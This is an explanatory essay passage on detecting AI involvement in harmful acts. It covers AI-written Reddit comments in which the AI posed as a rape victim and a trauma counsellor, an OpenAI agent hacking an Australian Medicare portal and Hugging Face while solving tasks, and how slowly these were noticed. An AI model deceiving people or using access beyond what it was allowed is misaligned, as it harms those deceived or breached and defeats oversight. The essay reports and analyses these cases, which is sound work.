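The accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments on Reddit, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In some of the comments, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

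That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules discourage people from accusing one another of bad faith, and some users may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Software did better than the members. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automatic filters had hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts. A filter can compare accounts in ways that someone reading one reply cannot, though it can also flag an account for behaving like a spammer without identifying AI.

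Forum members recognised each comment as an action and could usually see that it was meant to change somebody's mind, but they didn't realise that dozens of apparent strangers were working for one research team. The experiment is therefore a small example of a dispersed plan, although humans planned it. The replies also had to seem ordinary only to people who expected ordinary replies.

### The Medicare portal

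In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the agency that ran the site did not notice. The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacked a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

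| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |

Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on 24 September that the government had made the breach public. Much of the criticism concerned how long Australia had waited to hear about it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect what its agent had done, and at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which then left the email unread for about 35 hours.

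Only the first of these delays concerns the ability to recognise an agent. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to inform those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it should have told them much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. So OpenAI detected the breach late, and Services Australia missed it.

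OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The company found the breach by going back through records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It had evidence that no outsider could see, but at first did not use it well. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before that attack.

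Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", and there is no sign that the agent was trying to hide from the agency. The agency still missed it completely, because nobody was watching the website closely enough and the breach had no effect that anyone noticed. This differs from Natanz, where the engineers saw that their centrifuges were breaking but mistook the attack for a fault or a natural event.

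People could recognise the breach without understanding the agent's motives. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the more serious Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later came to see it as the result of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. A developer can learn a lot from its own records, and people already rely on AI to read them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

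### Attacks of uncertain origin

When no developer comes forward, investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI system took part in an attack, because a break-in that uses familiar methods leaves familiar traces whether a person or an AI carries it out. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the centre's view that the attacks used no new methods and were only faster, cheaper and more persistent.

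Speed is a clue that AI is involved in a cyberattack, but people have used automated scripts to attack computers for decades. AI's role can also vary, from writing a convincing email that a human sends to finding and exploiting a weakness without supervision. Investigators who recover only the email may be unable to tell which role it played.

Counting attacks can reveal a change that no single attack would show. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. AI is a plausible explanation, but a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, or a breach at a company that serves many others, could also produce hundreds of reports at once. Even if AI caused most of the increase, the total would not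 show which of the 830 breaches involved it.

The best evidence would often be a record of what the attacker asked a model to do. A company that runs the model on its own computers may have such records, as OpenAI did. But many of the attackers in the British warning used cheap open models, which people can run on their own machines, so the attackers may have the only records.
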